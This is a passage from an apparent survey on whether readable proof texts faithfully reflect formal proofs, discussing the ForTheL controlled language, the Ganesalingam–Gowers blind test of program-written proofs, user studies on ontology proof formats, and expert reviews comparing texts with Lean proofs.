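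A proof also depends on the calculus (the set of inference rules) used to produce it. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares three calculi for a simple ontology language and finds that they can give substantially different proofs of even a simple conclusion. If one reasoner answers a query and another supplies the proof, a user can expand every step without seeing how the first reasoner reached its answer.

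### Writing in a language the checker can read

A controlled language removes the gap between text and proof because the machine checks the text itself. *Modeling Human Proof Checking in the Naproche-SAD System* (Koepke, 2019) describes a system that accepts proofs written in ForTheL, a restricted mathematical English.

The system reads a proof sentence by sentence and translates each into first-order logic. It checks that the terms make sense, which for a fraction includes proving that the denominator isn't 0. Then it tries to prove the sentence from what came before. It handles easy cases itself and sends the rest to an automatic prover called E. If E fails, the system can try again with more premises.

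Koepke sets two proofs from Walter Rudin's analysis textbook beside their ForTheL versions. The first theorem is that for any positive real number x and any real number y, some multiple of x exceeds y. Both versions suppose that y is an upper bound of all the multiples, take the least upper bound α, and find a multiple of x larger than α. The ForTheL proof has shorter sentences and spells out one step that Rudin combines with another, but any mathematician could read it.

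This arrangement has no renderer that could misstate the theorem, since every sentence is a step of the checked proof. But the text leaves out part of the proof. Rudin's second theorem is that there is a fraction between any two real numbers, and part of the proof needs an integer m with m − 1 ≤ nx < m. Rudin gets it by using the first theorem twice to trap nx between two integers. The ForTheL version just tells the reader to take such an m, and the system has to find a justification. A reader can't tell from the text what that justification was or which earlier results it used. Controlled languages are therefore good at showing the statement and the main steps, but less good at showing which earlier results each step depends on.

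Style is a more obvious limit. The ForTheL proofs consist largely of short commands such as "Take a positive integer", and the author must phrase everything so the parser can read it. Koepke left open whether such languages could match the coverage and efficiency of other proof assistants. Farmer, in *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library*, regards this approach as ordinary formal mathematics in a different notation, and thinks proof assistants in general sacrifice communication for certification. Farmer also expects explaining a formal proof to be harder for language models than formalising a written one, because an explanation has to suit its audience. That may be too pessimistic about the writing, since ChatGPT drafted much of the readable account of Problem 728.

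Readers can still misunderstand a controlled text, because they don't parse it the way the machine does. ForTheL uses "is a" for both membership ("x · y is a real number") and inclusion ("a positive integer is a real number"). The parser distinguishes the two by fixed rules that the reader may not know. Kuhn's readers had similar trouble with "or".

Definitions can mislead even more. One of the ForTheL texts formalises a version of set theory in which some collections, called proper classes, are too large to be sets. It defines the singleton of x as the class of all sets z such that, if x is a set, z = x. If x is a set, this class has x as its only member, as the name suggests. But if x is a proper class, the "if" part is false, so every set meets the condition and the "singleton" contains every set. The machine can process this definition correctly, but a reader who skipped it might assume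 that a singleton always has exactly one member.

A renderer could also produce a controlled language instead of free English. A parser could then turn the text back into formulas and compare them with the originals, much as a proof assistant can test whether it can read its own output. Unlike a language model, a parser with fixed rules won't silently correct a mistake. This looks like the most reliable form of round trip, at least for readers willing to read controlled language.

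### Can readers tell?

Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, tested whether a program's proofs could pass as human-written. The program solves elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, using steps modelled on how mathematicians think. A template for each kind of step produces zero or more sentences. A second stage then improves the transitions between sentences. For example, it changes "Since A is open and x ∈ A" to "Therefore, since A is open" if the previous sentence has just stated that x is in A.

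Ganesalingam and Gowers took five problems and collected three proofs of each, one by their program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student. They posted all 15 on Gowers's blog and asked readers to comment and to award points for clarity and style, without mentioning that a program had written five of them. Nobody suspected it. Many readers criticised the program's proofs. They were also hard on the human proofs, but preferred them for most of the problems.

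A second post revealed that one proof of each theorem came from a program and invited readers to vote on which. Each problem drew at least 300 votes, and one drew over 1,000. Typically about half the voters picked the right proof, compared with the third expected from guessing among three. Slightly under half of those who were right said they were certain. Many readers noticed that all the program's proofs ended with "we are done", which gave them away.

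These texts were probably quite faithful, because the program built them from its own steps. But the experiment couldn't have shown this, since the readers never saw the steps. A human-sounding proof unrelated to the program's reasoning would have convinced them just as well. A language model can now write such a proof for almost any well-known theorem, so sounding human is even weaker evidence of faithfulness than it was in 2013.

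Making a text more human can even make it less faithful. To prove that the intersection of two open sets is open, the program has to choose a distance δ. It first works out what δ must satisfy, then takes the smaller of two earlier distances. The program's text included these steps, and readers disliked that. Ganesalingam and Gowers planned to have the program state the value at the start, as mathematicians do, and write a separate account of how it found the proof. The revised text would still be a good proof, but it would hide the order in which the program worked.

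### Does understanding a text show that it is faithful?

Comprehension might seem a better test than style. In *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues ran four studies of how well people understand proofs about ontologies in different formats. They made the proofs by hand but kept them close to what real systems produce.

| Study | Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
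| 1 | 16 students with some logic | Each saw long and short proofs, as text and as trees | They rated short proofs as easier |
| 2 | 101 people online | A test of general reasoning, then logic tasks | The test predicted scores on the tasks |
| 3 | 173 people online | Each saw text and trees, with and without interaction | They ranked trees above text, but scores did not differ significantly |
| 4 | 108 people online | Each saw either text or trees | The reasoning test did not predict scores, so the researchers compared no further |

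The third study is also relevant to unfolding text, because its interactive version let participants reveal the sentences one at a time and highlight the premises behind each. The proofs used nonsense words, such as "woal" and "luxis", so that nobody could rely on general knowledge. Participants answered questions such as which parts of a summary were wrong. Neither interaction nor the tree format improved their scores. However, the average was only 2.36 out of 12, so the tasks may have been too hard to reveal a difference. The clearest finding is that people's preferences didn't predict how well they understood the proofs.

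Even a perfect score would not have shown that a text was faithful, because the questions were about the proof as displayed. A reader could understand the argument that uses a rule about dogs and still not know how the system reasoned. The Halo professors were in a similar position because they graded explanations without seeing the proofs.

Researchers can use a comprehension test to check a rendering if they base the questions on the derivation instead of the text. They could ask readers of the Rex proof whether Rex would still be a mammal if he turned out to be exceptional. Readers of the version with the misplaced "then" might well answer no. Asking which rules the system used would expose the substituted proof. This would be a practical version of Halo's test with a fluent student, and it would account for the mistakes real readers make. But a wrong answer may come from the reader's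 own mistake and not from an error in the text, so researchers would also need to test readers of an accurate version for comparison.

The most direct evidence comes from people who compare the text and the formal proof side by side. Hattori graded individual step descriptions this way. Mao and colleagues asked 14 people familiar with Lean to compare PISTIS's proofs with those of an earlier project, without telling them which was which. PISTIS averaged 4.52 for following Euclid's steps, against 3.68 for the earlier project, and the reviewers thought it represented the textbook better in 73% of comparisons. These judgements concern faithfulness because the reviewers could see both the text and the formal proof.

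Experts who can see both versions still disagree and miss errors. When three reviewers judged the Lean statements that Zhang and colleagues had rejected, any two of them agreed only about 70 to 75% of the time. The majority also passed a translation that had dropped the condition a ≤ b, and Lean confirmed that the statement is false without it.
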